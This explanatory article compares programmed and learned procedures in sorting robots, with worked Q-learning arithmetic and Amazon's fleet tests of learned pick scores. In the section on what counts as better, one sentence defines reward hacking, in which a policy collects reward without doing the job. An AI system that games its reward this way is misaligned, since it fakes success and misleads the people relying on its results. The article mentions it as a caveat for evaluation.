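# Learned versus preprogrammed behaviour in sorting robots: how a machine can find a better procedure than its designers specified

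## How does a programmed sorting robot differ from one that learns?

A sorting robot takes items out of a mixed pile or stream and puts each one where it belongs. Warehouses use them for parcels, and Google has tried them on office waste. Engineers can program every step the robot carries out, or they can give it a goal and a way to practise so that it learns the steps itself. A robot that learns this way sometimes develops a *procedure* (a sequence of actions for doing the task) that its engineers neither wrote nor foresaw, and some of these procedures work better than the ones the engineers had in mind.

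### A pile of parcels

Amazon uses robot arms to separate single parcels from a pile on a conveyor belt, a task called *singulation*, so that the next machine can handle each parcel alone. The pile contains cardboard boxes, padded envelopes and plastic mailing bags, some of them half buried. Each arm lifts a parcel with a flat tool that has eight suction cups and sets it on a small vehicle, which carries it to the right drop point. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes the work in enough detail to follow it step by step.

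A camera above the belt records a colour image and a depth image, which gives the distance to each visible point. Software then outlines every parcel, a step called segmentation, and proposes one or more *picks* for each. A pick is one attempt to take hold of an item and move it, and in this cell it consists of a contact point, a tool angle and a set of cups to switch on. The system ranks the candidates, and a planner works down the list until it finds one the arm can reach without hitting anything. The arm carries out that pick, the robot scans the parcel and sets it down, and the cycle starts again with a new picture. The order of the list matters a great deal because checking every candidate would take too long at warehouse pace.

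Other sorting robots go through much the same steps, though some merge several into one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) reduces the steps to a loop of seeing, thinking and acting, in which each action changes what the sensors pick up next.

A programmed procedure for the parcel arm could be as short as this:

1. Outline the parcels in the image.
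2. Choose the parcel whose top surface is highest.
3. Grip it near the centre, with as many suction cups as fit.
4. If the arm cannot reach it safely, go to the next highest.
5. If the parcel drops, start again from step 1.

This procedure is sensible, but each line rests on an assumption about parcels. Step 2 assumes that the highest parcel lies free. Li and colleagues describe cases where this step fails. One end of a long package may stick out at the top while the rest lies under its neighbours, and ranking by height is useless for parcels lying flat on the belt. Step 3 assumes that the weight sits near the middle, which no camera can confirm, and that nothing blocks a central grip. Step 5 has a less obvious flaw, which is that the robot keeps no memory of failed attempts, so if the pile hasn't changed, it will choose the same parcel and the same grip again.

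Engineers can change the rule, but the replacement rests on its own assumptions. Picking the largest parcel first should clear the most space, but if a small box lies on top of a large one, the arm lifts both. Picking uncovered parcels first deals with the overlap, but it depends on accurate outlines and doesn't account for whether the arm can reach the parcel. Rules of thumb like these are called *heuristics*. Engineers can combine them and add exceptions, but Li and colleagues judge that covering every case by hand quickly becomes intractable.

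Factories traditionally avoid the problem by making the robot's surroundings predictable. Gammelli and colleagues describe how, in classical automation, engineers anticipate the variations during design, build in a response to each, and arrange the workspace so that few surprises occur. This works for a welding line, but much less well for a heap of parcels from unknown senders.

### The vocabulary of practice

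The five-line program is one example of a *policy*, a mapping from what the robot senses to what it does next. A policy can be programmed or learned. It is usually denoted π(u | x), the probability of taking action u in state x. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for choosing an action. The parcel arm uses the camera picture and the arm's position in place of the state, but these are incomplete because neither shows what is inside a box.

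An *action* is whatever the policy can select. Designers decide how large each action is, from "lift parcel seven by its centre" down to "move the tool two centimetres to the left", and this limits what the robot can learn through practice. An arm that can select only whole picks may learn a new order of parcels or a new choice of grip. An arm that selects small movements may also learn to nudge one parcel aside before lifting another, even though its designers didn't define a nudging action.

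The *reward* is the number that training pushes upward, and designers choose it to stand for the task. Here it could be 1 when a single parcel lands on the vehicle and 0 otherwise. It contains nothing about which parcel to take or where to grip it. An *episode* is one complete run at the task, in this case from the first picture to the moment the parcel lands or falls. In *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error, actions followed by more reward become more likely. Formally, the method looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

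r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The discount is not a technicality. With γ at 0.9, a delivery at step 5 counts for 0.59 and the same delivery at step 10 for 0.35, so training favours quick procedures even though no line of the program mentions speed.

A robot learns little without *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their results. The parcel arm might take the third-highest parcel, or grip a bag near its edge. Most such trials go badly, but a robot that never explores keeps using the first method that works tolerably.

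Failed trials take time and can damage parcels, and sometimes the robot, so engineers often start in *simulation*, where a computer model of the arm and pile can make far more attempts than a real arm could. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) gives the further reason that feedback from a real robot may arrive late or incomplete. But some parcels, such as half-empty plastic bags, fold and slip in ways that are hard to model.

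A *demonstration* avoids much of the trial and error. In imitation learning, a person steers the arm through the task while a computer records the sensor readings and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements in similar situations. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, gives two advantages of this method: nobody has to design a reward, and the robot faces less risk from exploration. The drawback is that the training does not directly encourage the policy to go beyond what people showed it.

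Many robots that learn do so between shifts rather than while they work. Google's waste-sorting robots used one version of their policy for about a week. Engineers then retrained it on the new recordings and sent out the next version. During the week, each robot ran a *frozen policy*, one that does not change while in use.

### Goal, actions and order

Designers can specify the goal of a sorting task, the actions available to the robot, and the order in which the robot uses them. The five-line program fixes all three, although the goal is only implicit. With reinforcement learning, designers usually specify the actions and express the goal as a reward, leaving the robot to learn the order.

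A 2014 simulation, reported in *Reinforcement-Driven Shaping of Sequence Learning in Neural Dynamics*, separates programmed from learned behaviour unusually clearly. Luciw, Kazerounian and colleagues gave a mobile robot seven behaviours: search for the target, approach it, turn the arm towards it, reach, close the gripper, open the gripper, and approach the deposit point. They built each behaviour by hand, including its stopping condition, and left the robot to learn only the sequence. It received a reward when a block of a given colour landed in the container.

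If the designers don't specify the order of steps, the robot can take a long time to find it. A robot that picks at random among n behaviours has a 1/nᵐ chance of hitting on a particular sequence of m steps. Luciw and colleagues ran their comparison with four behaviours and a rewarded sequence of five, which gives one chance in 1,024, and the chance shrinks quickly as either number grows. So they also tried *shaping*, in which the trainer gives smaller rewards along the way. With a reward for each correct step after the first, the robot learned much faster on average. But an engineer who rewards every correct step has in effect specified the order through the reward instead of the program, and rewarding only some of the steps specifies part of it.

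Imitation learning fits this scheme less neatly. The designers may never state the goal as a number, but the demonstrations contain a lot of information about the order of steps. The designers have specified a sequence by example, and the policy must learn when each part of it applies.

### Four designs

Programmed and learned behaviour therefore differ in degree. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides a robot's work into high-level planning, generating movements, and controlling the motors. Engineers can use learning in one layer and conventional methods in the next. For example, a language model may propose where the gripper should go, and an ordinary motion planner may compute the path. Four designs for a sorting robot illustrate this range.

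| Design | What people write | What the machine learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules throughout | How to separate items in the image, which to take, where to grip, how to move, what to do after a failure | Nothing |
| Rules with a learned score | How to propose picks, which measurements describe them, the reach and collision checks | Item outlines; an estimate of each pick's chance of success |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Which demonstrations to keep, which sensor readings to supply | The mapping from images to movements, including the order people showed |
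| Reinforcement learning from image to motion | The reward, the available movements, the safety limits, often a starter script | The mapping from images to movements, with the order found largely by trial |

Pure examples of the top row are fairly rare. Even the hand-written rankings that Amazon's engineers used for comparison relied on a trained network to outline the parcels. A parcel robot with no learning at all would need a hand-written rule for where one item ends and the next begins, such as a jump in height in the depth image. That rule would fail on two flat envelopes lying side by side.

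Amazon's robot combines written rules with a learned score. Li and colleagues trained a model on about 395,000 past picks, each recorded as a success or failure. Its inputs are measurements that engineers selected, including the height of the package, how flat its surface is, how many suction cups touch it and how squarely they meet it. Its output is the probability that a pick will succeed. The rest of the system is conventionally engineered. In the production version, a written rule placed uncovered parcels before covered ones, and the learned score broke ties and chose the grip. The model rates one pick at a time and doesn't plan a sequence, but the order in which parcels leave the pile now depends partly on patterns it learned from past picks, which no engineer specified.

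The company Figure used imitation to train humanoid robots on nearly the same task, turning packages so that the barcode faces down for scanning. By the company's own measurements, reported in *Scaling Helix*, raising the amount of demonstration data from 10 to 60 hours cut the handling time from about 6.84 to 4.31 seconds per package and increased the share of correctly turned barcodes from 88.2% to 94.4%. The robot also pats wrinkled plastic flat before scanning. No programmer coded this, but the company says the robot learned it from demonstrations, so it is hardly the machine's invention. People also shape the procedure less visibly, by selecting the demonstrations and coaching the operators who give them. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes how Figure discarded slow and failed demonstrations, kept some in which the operator recovered from a mishap, and coached operators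 towards uniform methods.

Google's waste sorters leave the order of actions most open. Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep RL at Scale*, trained a policy that takes in a camera image and a few readings from the robot's own body and, about once a second, selects a movement of the arm or the base, or ends the episode. The reward was 1 if a misplaced object ended up in the correct bin and 0 if not. The robot samples possible movements, a network estimates each one's chance of leading to success, and the robot carries out the best-rated one. Amazon's model also ranks options by a learned score, but it scores complete picks laid out by other software, whereas Google's scores each short movement by what may follow from it, so the robot can learn the whole manoeuvre.

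Yet it relied on a good deal of hand-written material. Practice began with a script that grasped an object about 20% of the time, because a robot starting from nothing would almost never have earned a reward. The team set 15 training tasks of rising difficulty, from "grasp anything" to the full sort. They confined the arm to a box around the waste trays and set it to stop when the force at the wrist passed 7 newtons. A separately trained vision model marked each misplaced object and the bin it belonged in.

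### What counts as better

A learned procedure is better than the one its designers specified if it does the task they wanted more successfully or faster. The comparison must use the same kind of robot and the same kind of pile, and the designers' rule must be a serious attempt, since almost any procedure beats a careless one. A learned procedure may improve success but not speed, as when an arm drops fewer parcels but takes longer over each. A higher reward is not enough to show improvement, because a policy can sometimes collect reward without doing the job, a failure known as reward hacking.

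A robot that learns can also work faster than its teachers without finding a better procedure. Figure reports that its robot handled packages faster than the people who had demonstrated the task. The extra speed came from ordinary engineering, which compressed each learned movement into less time and played it back.

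## How can trial and error produce a sequence that nobody wrote?

Adding even one step can improve a familiar procedure. Suppose an arm has to lift an item that touches its neighbours. It can grasp the item directly, which takes 3 seconds and works half the time because the neighbours get in the gripper's way. Or it can push the item first, which takes 1.5 seconds and frees the item with probability 0.8. Grasping a freed item also takes 3 seconds but succeeds with probability 0.95. A failed grasp or push leaves the situation unchanged. These numbers are illustrative, but real robots have learned to push items apart and to regrasp them.

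An engineer in a hurry would write "grasp, and if that fails, grasp again". Call the average time this takes T. The first attempt costs 3 seconds, and half the time the arm is then back where it began, with T still ahead of it. So T = 3 + 0.5T, which gives T = 6.00 seconds. The same reasoning gives a shortcut: an action that takes t seconds and works with probability p takes t/p seconds on average until it works. Pushing first therefore takes

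1.5/0.8 + 3/0.95 = 1.875 + 3.158 = 5.03 seconds.

This cuts the time by about 16%. The push is part of the best procedure available to this arm, even though it earns no reward itself, because it puts no item in a bin and only helps the grasp that follows.

Different numbers can easily reverse the result. If a push takes s seconds, pushing first takes s/0.8 + 3.158 seconds, which exceeds the direct grasp's 6 seconds once s is more than about 2.27. The direct grasp also wins if it succeeds 60% of the time instead of 50%, or if a push frees the item only half the time. A programmer may never have measured any of these quantities, and they probably differ between a carton and a half-empty bag. Someone who knew them could do the calculation on paper and write the rule by hand. Through trial and error, the robot gets these measurements and compares the options in each situation it meets.

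The sequence a robot learns also depends on how it is penalised. Grasping directly takes 2 actions on average, while pushing first takes 1/0.8 + 1/0.95 = 2.30, so a robot that loses a point for every action should learn to grasp directly. It should learn to push first only if it loses a point for every second instead.

### The value of an action

A learning robot needs some way to credit the push with what it makes possible. One widely used way is to estimate, for each situation and each action, how well things will go from there on. This estimate is the *action value*, written Q(x, u) for action u in state x. It is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes u now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

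Q(x, u) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(x′, u′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, x′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions u′ available in that state, and γ is the discount factor. The value of an action is the average, over the possible outcomes, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

For the arm, the reward is minus the number of seconds spent, with no discount (γ = 1). The sums are easier to read with the sign reversed, so that Q is the expected time until the item is in hand and the best action is the one with the lowest Q. If the arm always grasps an item that is free, only three values matter:

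- Q(free, grasp) = 3 + 0.05 × Q(free, grasp), which gives 3.16.
- Q(touching, push) = 1.5 + 0.8 × 3.16 + 0.2 × Q(touching, push), which gives 5.03.
- Q(touching, grasp) = 3 + 0.5 × 5.03, which gives 5.52.

The last figure is 5.52 rather than 6.00 because Q is calculated as if the arm behaves in the best way after its first action. If one direct grasp fails, pushing next would be better than grasping again.

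Solving the equations this way requires the probabilities, which the robot doesn't have. Christopher Watkins devised a method called *Q-learning* that does without them, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave a detailed proof that it works under certain conditions. The robot starts with arbitrary estimates. After each action it moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards what has just happened:

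new Q(x, u) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, u) + α × (seconds taken + lowest Q in the next state)

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves in each update. The time remaining is zero once the robot is holding the item. For the next state, the update uses the robot's current estimate, which may be badly wrong at first. Updating each estimate from a later one passes information back to earlier states.

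### Twelve updates by hand

In this example, all three estimates start at 0 and the step size is 0.5, so each update averages the old estimate with the new evidence. The arm always takes the action with the lower estimate and grasps if the two are equal. The table shows the arm handling five items, with one plausible set of chance outcomes.

| Item | What happens | Q(touching, grasp) | Q(touching, push) | Q(free, grasp) |
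|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Grasp fails, push fails, push works, grasp works | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Push works, grasp works | 1.50 | 2.06 | 2.25 |
| 3 | Grasp works | 2.25 | 2.06 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Push works, grasp works | 2.25 | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| 5 | Grasp fails, push works, grasp works | 3.75 | 3.52 | 2.81 |

On the first item, the direct grasp fails after 3 seconds, and its estimate becomes half of 0 plus half of 3, or 1.50. The push's estimate is still 0, which is better, so the arm tries the push. It fails once, which raises its estimate to 0.75, and then works. The estimate for grasping a free item is still 0, so the update counts only the push's own time of 1.5 seconds, and the push's estimate becomes half of 0.75 plus half of 1.5, or 1.125. The arm then grasps the free item, and the estimate for that grasp rises to 1.50.

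The two steps become connected on the second item. The push works again, but this time the state it leads to has an estimate of 1.50. The new estimate for the push is half of 1.125 plus half of (1.5 + 1.5), which is 2.06, and it now includes something the robot learned by grasping. With each later success, the estimate for grasping a free item becomes more accurate, and the next push passes that information back another step.

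No line of the program contains the sequence "push, then grasp". After five items, the arm pushes because the push has the lower number, 3.52 against 3.75, and it then grasps because the item is free.

The lead is also partly luck. The true gap between the two actions is about half a second, but a direct grasp followed by the best procedure takes 3 seconds if the grasp works and about 8 if it doesn't. With a step size of 0.5, whether one grasp works makes a difference of about 2.5 seconds to the estimate, so the ranking will keep flipping. This is why the proof by Watkins and Dayan requires step sizes that shrink, but not too fast. Their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares must be finite. A step size of 1 divided by the number of tries so far (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) meets both requirements.

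### Passing credit back

The *credit assignment* problem is to work out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result. Q-learning solves it one step at a time, which can be slow. If the only reward comes at the end of a ten-step sequence, and the robot updates each value as it acts, the reward's effect spreads back one step per successful run and reaches the first action on the tenth run. Engineers speed this up by storing past actions and applying the update rule to them again.

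A set of simulations separates the effect of passing credit back from the effect of allowing pushes. In *Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2018) trained an arm to clear toy blocks from a table using only grasps and straight 10-centimetre pushes. A successful grasp earned a reward of 1. In the main version, a push earned 0.5 if it visibly changed the scene, whether or not it helped a later grasp. The designers therefore encouraged pushing but did not specify its purpose.

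The researchers then removed the reward for pushes, so a push could gain value only from the grasps that followed it. The arm learned more slowly and ended only slightly worse, with 70 to 80% of its grasps succeeding on ten scattered blocks. The share of pushes followed immediately by a successful grasp also rose during training, as expected if the learning algorithm was crediting pushes for later grasps.

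A third version, by contrast, scored each push only on whether it changed the scene and gave it no credit for later grasps. This arm cleared the table of 30 blocks in 54.5% of runs, compared with 90.9% for an arm that could not push and 100% for the full method. Zeng and colleagues think it tended to keep pushing blocks until they left the workspace. An extra action can therefore make a robot perform worse if the action's score doesn't depend on what follows.

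The credit an action receives for a later grasp also depends on the discount factor, which Zeng and colleagues set at 0.5 per action. They trained a second version with a factor of 0.2, in which a grasp two actions away counts for 0.04 instead of 0.25. This version improved faster at first, but on 11 deliberately awkward arrangements it ended up removing 53.7 blocks per 100 actions, compared with 60.1 for the original, and completing 79.1% of runs, compared with 82.7%. This is modest evidence that giving later rewards more weight helps in this task.

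### What the robot must be able to try

Training can give credit only to actions that the robot can take. If the designers of the example arm had supplied only a grasp, training would have settled at 6 seconds, and nobody would have discovered that a second could be saved. Zeng and colleagues note that their arm's fixed movements limit it in this way. For instance, it could not push and grasp at the same time or topple a block. Such an arm learns when, where and in which direction to push, but one could fairly object that it did not invent pushing, since engineers put the push on its list of actions.

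The robot must also try each available action more than once. In the worked example it did so without any special arrangement, because every action takes time and every estimate started at 0, so an untried action always looked better than a tried one. If the estimate for the push had started at 60 seconds, the arm would in practice never have tried it. The estimate for the direct grasp would have stayed around 6 seconds, and nothing in the robot's experience would have shown that the estimate for the push was wrong.

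Starting values and small penalties can make a big difference on longer tasks. Suppose the only reward is a 1 at the goal, and the robot's estimate of every action's value starts at 0. All actions look equal until the first success, so the robot wanders. Earlier work had concluded that a Q-learner with no prior knowledge might need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that the problem becomes tractable if the designers penalise every action or change the starting values.

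The cruder and more common method is to act at random some of the time. Zeng and colleagues made half of the arm's actions random at first and gradually reduced the share to one in ten. During testing, the random actions stopped and the arm always took its best-rated action, so it could repeat a useless movement for as long as the picture stayed the same, which is the flaw in step 5 of the parcel program. To avoid this, they let the network keep learning very slightly during each test.

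### Getting to the first success

Many sorting tasks have a *sparse reward*, which comes only when the whole job is done. Until an attempt succeeds, the robot has no reward to credit to its earlier actions. Engineers can produce early successes in several ways, but each also narrows the range of procedures the robot is likely to find.

One way to start is with a written script, as Google did with its waste sorters. If the script always grasps directly, the records contain only direct grasps, and the learner can't tell from them what a push would have achieved. Herzog and colleagues wanted the recorded movements to resemble those the trained policy would later choose among, so they ran the script's targets through the same imperfect search that the policy would use to select its movements. The added variation gave the learner some examples of actions near the script's path, but none of methods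 that nobody had thought to script.

When a robot practises in simulation, the procedures it learns depend on the simulator's physics. In the example, a simulator with slightly wrong friction might free the item in half of all pushes instead of four in five. Pushing first would then take 6.16 seconds, and training would discard a method that works on the real table. An error could equally lead training to keep a method that fails there. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-guided policy for fitting a drawer that succeeded in 84% of simulated trials and 15% of real ones. Their policy for inserting a peg did better in reality than in simulation, so it is hard to predict even whether a policy will do better or worse outside the simulator.

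A simulator can also start the robot partway through a task. Yin and colleagues began training runs from a random mix of four situations: the gripper away from the object, close to it, already holding it in the air, or in contact with it near its final position. The policy first learned to succeed from near the goal and later from further back, just as credit spread backward in the worked example. Starting near the goal produces early successes without showing the robot a complete solution. The team also rewarded the robot for moving the object closer to its target and keeping the gripper near the object, so the reward wasn't purely sparse. A program that proposes grips generated the starts, and when the team restricted the range of grips, learning took longer and succeeded less often.

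Practising an easier task first can help a robot learn a harder one. Xu (2025), in *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity*, trained a gripper to find objects buried in beads by touch, and it did better when it had first practised on a bare table. However, the robot may carry over habits that suit the easier task but not the harder one.

Demonstrations help most directly and can narrow the search the most. If the person steering the arm always grasps directly, imitation reproduces the 6-second procedure and any mistakes in it. Reinforcement learning can depart from the demonstrations, but not always with much success. Yin and colleagues compared their method with three others that each received 100 successful demonstrations. These three made some progress when the object always started in almost the same place. When it could start anywhere in a wide area, they often learned the end of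 the task but struggled to complete it from the beginning.

### Evolving whole procedures

Trial and error can also work without assigning values to single actions. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* describes *policy search*, which runs complete policies and looks for the one that collects the most reward. *Evolutionary search* does this with a population of policies. A computer runs each one on the task, keeps the best, and copies them with small random changes, sometimes mixing parts of two. It repeats this process, often for hundreds of generations.

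The push can emerge this way too. Suppose each policy is one number, the probability of pushing when the item touches its neighbours. On average, a policy that pushes 10% of the time takes 5.85 seconds per item, one that pushes 50% of the time takes 5.40, and one that pushes 90% of the time takes 5.10. Selection for speed therefore raises the number over the generations, although nothing in the process estimates the value of a push or records that it came before a successful grasp. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used this kind of evolution on a simulated robot that collects cans.

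Because selection uses only the total, it can work with a policy of almost any form, including one whose sensors detect only part of the state. It is also inefficient. Everything a good policy does gets the same credit, so a pointless habit, such as opening the gripper twice, can survive for generations alongside a useful one. Each policy also needs a long test. If the 6.00-second and 5.03-second procedures each handle only ten items, the slower one will come out ahead in roughly one comparison in four, but with a hundred items each, this becomes rare. Even so, evolution can compete with other methods on some hard problems. According to the reading notes in the textbook's 2023 edition, *References and Further Reading*, Such and colleagues (2017) showed this for genetic algorithms, a common form of evolutionary search.

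### Why the best procedure can stay hidden

A search can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a procedure that is better than any similar procedure but not the best overall. A small change to the example creates one. Suppose a push takes only 1 second, but the item is wedged between two neighbours and needs two successful pushes to free it. Until then, a direct grasp works half the time. Grasping alone takes 6.00 seconds on average. Adding one successful push before the grasps raises this to 7.25 seconds, and adding two lowers it to 5.66. An evolutionary search that changes one step at a time would have to keep the 7.25-second procedure to reach the 5.66-second one, but selection discards it because it is slower than grasping alone.

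Q-learning with a complete table of values would eventually overcome this obstacle. Watkins and Dayan prove that the estimates converge on the true values with probability 1, and their argument extends to tasks without a discount if every course of action eventually reaches the goal. But the proof requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often, and they add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in such a general setting without this condition. Real training stops after days or months, and usually spends most of that time on procedures that already looked good. According to Yin and colleagues, extra computing power alone doesn't solve this problem, because standard exploration keeps returning to the same narrow set of situations.

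Filling in the complete table of values is also impractical. For any one image of its workspace, the arm of Zeng and colleagues had 1,605,632 possible actions. At about 10 seconds each, trying them all once would take roughly six months, and the blocks would have moved after the first few. Engineers therefore replace the table with a neural network that estimates values from the image, a method called *function approximation*. A push at one spot also changes the network's estimates for similar spots, which let the real arm learn from fewer than 2,000 actions.

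The same sharing removes the guarantee that Q-learning will converge to the correct values. Watkins and Dayan warn that it may fail to do so when anything other than a table holds the values. An update that improves the estimate for a carton may worsen the estimate for a padded envelope with a similar outline. And if the network cannot distinguish an item touching its neighbours from one lying free, a policy without memory cannot reliably push in one case and grasp in the other, however long the robot practises.

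## Has learning beaten engineers' rules in working sorting robots?

Amazon has run learned and programmed methods side by side on the same robot arms, so its results are the most direct evidence on this question. The arms belong to a fleet called Robin, short for Robot Induction, which picked as many as 5 million parcels a day in 2023. A pick fails when the arm finds no parcel it can reach without a collision, misses or drops the parcel it tries to lift, or lifts two at once.

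### The order the engineers wrote

Amazon's engineers had three main rules for deciding which parcel to take first. Under "highest first", the arm starts at the top of the pile, where it can probably reach the parcel without hitting its neighbours or lifting them too. "Largest first" clears space, and a parcel showing more surface should be easier to hold. Under "least covered first", software works out which parcels overlap which, then lists the uncovered ones, followed by those covered only by uncovered ones, and so on down the pile.

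The engineers' best combination of rules picked the least covered parcel first and, in a tie, the higher one. The arm gripped each parcel near its centre with as many suction cups as would fit. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) report in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that the engineers started with the simplest rules and replaced them with more advanced ones over time, so a method that beats this combination improves on several rounds of engineering.

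### Learning from recorded picks

The alternative to the engineers' rules was the model that estimates each pick's chance of success. Amazon trained it on 335,226 successful picks and 59,646 failed ones. Failures are rare in normal operation, so the engineers deliberately overrepresented them in the training data. They made up about 15% of the training examples, compared with about 6% of the test examples. This probably makes the model underestimate each pick's chance of success, but ranking picks only requires their scores to be in the right order.

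To test how well the model ranks picks, Li and colleagues measured how often it gave a randomly chosen successful pick a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The result was 0.755 for picks near the centre of a parcel. The model ranked about one pair in four wrongly, partly because some picks failed for reasons it had no data on, such as worn suction cups.

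The programmed arm gripped parcels as close to the centre as it could, so the training records contained little about grips elsewhere. The model therefore had few examples for judging off-centre grips, which an arm sometimes needs to avoid a neighbouring parcel or a fixture on the belt. The engineers replaced about 41,000 of the 395,000 training picks with picks spread across the parcels. On test picks that were similarly spread out, the score rose from 0.802 to 0.848, while on central picks it barely changed, from 0.755 to 0.758. The training set stayed the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the picks. This was a simple form of exploration, because the arm tried grips that the existing rule would not have chosen.

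A network given only a colour image of the parcel scored 0.570 on central picks, little better than guessing. The measurements engineers had chosen, such as how squarely the suction cups meet the surface, evidently contributed a great deal.

### The fleet test

Amazon's engineers used to judge a new method by comparing performance before and after they introduced it. Such comparisons are prone to bias and become unreliable when both methods already succeed more than 90% of the time. For the main experiment, the company instead ran six methods across the fleet and gave each a small share of the work, about 1.16 million picks.

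| Which parcel comes first | Where the arm grips it | Failed picks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least covered, then highest | Near the centre | 89,378 | 92.28% |
| Highest | Near the centre | 89,866 | 92.24% |
| Least covered, then highest | Anywhere on the parcel | 109,193 | 90.57% |
| Least covered, then best learned score | Near the centre | 83,535 | 92.78% |
| Best learned score | Near the centre | 72,789 | 93.73% |
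| Best learned score | Anywhere on the parcel | 79,820 | 93.10% |

Replacing the engineers' order with the learned score raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%. This cut the failure rate by about 19%, from 7.72% to 6.27%. With this many picks, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of even 0.1 percentage points.

Using the learned score only to break ties and choose the grip gained half a point over the engineers' rules. Using it to order the parcels as well added another 0.95 points. The two methods differ only in the order of parcels, so about two thirds of the total improvement came from the new order.

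Li and colleagues suggest that the written rules, which rely heavily on height, favoured tall but unstable parcels. The learned score combines height with the parcel's position, surface tilt and neighbours. In the scenes they examined, the model gave lower scores to parcels close to the conveyor wall, where the tool may hit the wall or fail to reach the right angle. It also sometimes ranked a flat-topped box above soft packages that the covering rule would have put first.

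Height is probably only part of the explanation, since putting uncovered parcels first also seems to have hurt performance. The method that used the learned score only to break ties no longer favoured the higher parcel, yet it still did worse than the method that dropped the covering rule. The covering rule also did almost no better than the much simpler "highest first" rule (92.28% against 92.24%), a difference small enough to be chance.

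The learned score worked better when the arm followed one of the engineers' rules and chose only among grips near the parcel's centre. The arm can consider only a limited number of candidates, and central ones are better on average. Allowing off-centre grips lowered performance by 1.7 points with the written rules but by only 0.6 with the learned score, because the model could distinguish good grips from bad ones.

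In an earlier comparison of about 180,000 picks, a version with the learned score also did better than the rules, succeeding in 96.20% of picks against 95.02%. The paper's count of successful picks for the learned version is inconsistent with its total, so the larger test is safer to rely on. Success rates also differ between the two tests, so only comparisons within a test are informative.

### A better order without a plan

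Amazon's model learned from records of past picks, whereas a Q-learning robot would learn by trial and error. It rates each pick separately, without predicting how the pile will look afterwards, but the order it produces can still look planned.

Suppose, for illustration, that a flat box rests on the edge of a plastic bag. The arm can lift the box with probability 0.97, and the bag with probability 0.75 while the box is there and 0.93 once it has gone. The arm takes the box first because 0.97 is the higher score, and a new picture then shows that the bag has become easier to lift. Clearing both parcels this way takes 1/0.97 + 1/0.93 = 2.11 picks on average, compared with 2.36 if the arm starts with the bag. No part of the software represents the purpose of moving the box to get at the bag, though an observer might infer it. Li and colleagues say the ranking has two benefits: more first attempts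 succeed, and harder parcels become easier once the easy ones around them have gone.

The same method can also choose badly. If the box is awkward and the chance of picking it successfully is only 0.74, the arm starts with the bag, whose chance is 0.75. Starting with the bag takes 2.68 picks on average, compared with 2.43 for starting with the box. A robot that also considered how the first pick affects later ones would choose the box.

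The score also gives no credit for pushing objects apart, because a push delivers no parcel. Li and colleagues consider such pushes too slow for fast industrial work. Amazon's model could improve only the order of the parcels and the choice among grips that other software proposed.

### From the order to the grip

Later in 2023, Li and colleagues reported that the learned score had fully replaced the ordering rules in the fleet, which was by then handling up to 6 million parcels a day. Engineers' rules still generated the candidate grips. For each parcel, the software fits the largest possible ellipse inside the outline and looks up a list of precalculated grips for an ellipse of that size. Each grip places as many suction cups as possible inside the ellipse, as near the centre as possible. The lookup is very fast, but it can miss the best grip, and occasionally every grip on the list fails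 the reach and collision checks even though a workable grip exists.

*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Amazon's next study (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025), applied learning to the grips themselves. The researchers took 1,000 picks by real arms, shifted the position and rotation of each grip slightly at random, and used an existing success model to score the grip before and after. They then trained a second model to predict which shift would raise the score. This model adjusts grips from the usual software in a few small steps. In one example, the adjustments made room for a third suction cup where the original grip had used two. In another, they moved the cups off the shipping label, which suction can tear away.

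The team compared the arms with and without these adjustments, using 1 million picks for each. The share of missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, a 19% reduction, which the paper rounds to 20%. When a missed parcel stays on the belt, the arm has to try again. A parcel that falls beside the belt can block the cell until a person removes it, and it may be damaged or lost.

The comparison group, which the paper calls a heuristic baseline, already used a learned score to rank its picks, so the experiment measures what learned adjustments add to a partly learned system. The experiment also took place in test cells that resemble Amazon's warehouse cells, and the effect on a working line might be different.

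With the adjusted grips, the arm lifted two or more parcels together slightly more often, in 0.89% of picks, up from 0.84%. Li and colleagues suspect that a better grip also makes it easier to pick up a neighbouring parcel. The success model had learned to predict only missed picks, so nothing in its training discouraged lifting several parcels at once. If missed picks and multiple picks don't overlap, their combined rate fell from 3.07% to 2.69%. That is a reduction of about 12%, smaller than the headline figure. The arm still found no feasible grip in about 4.5% of scenes.

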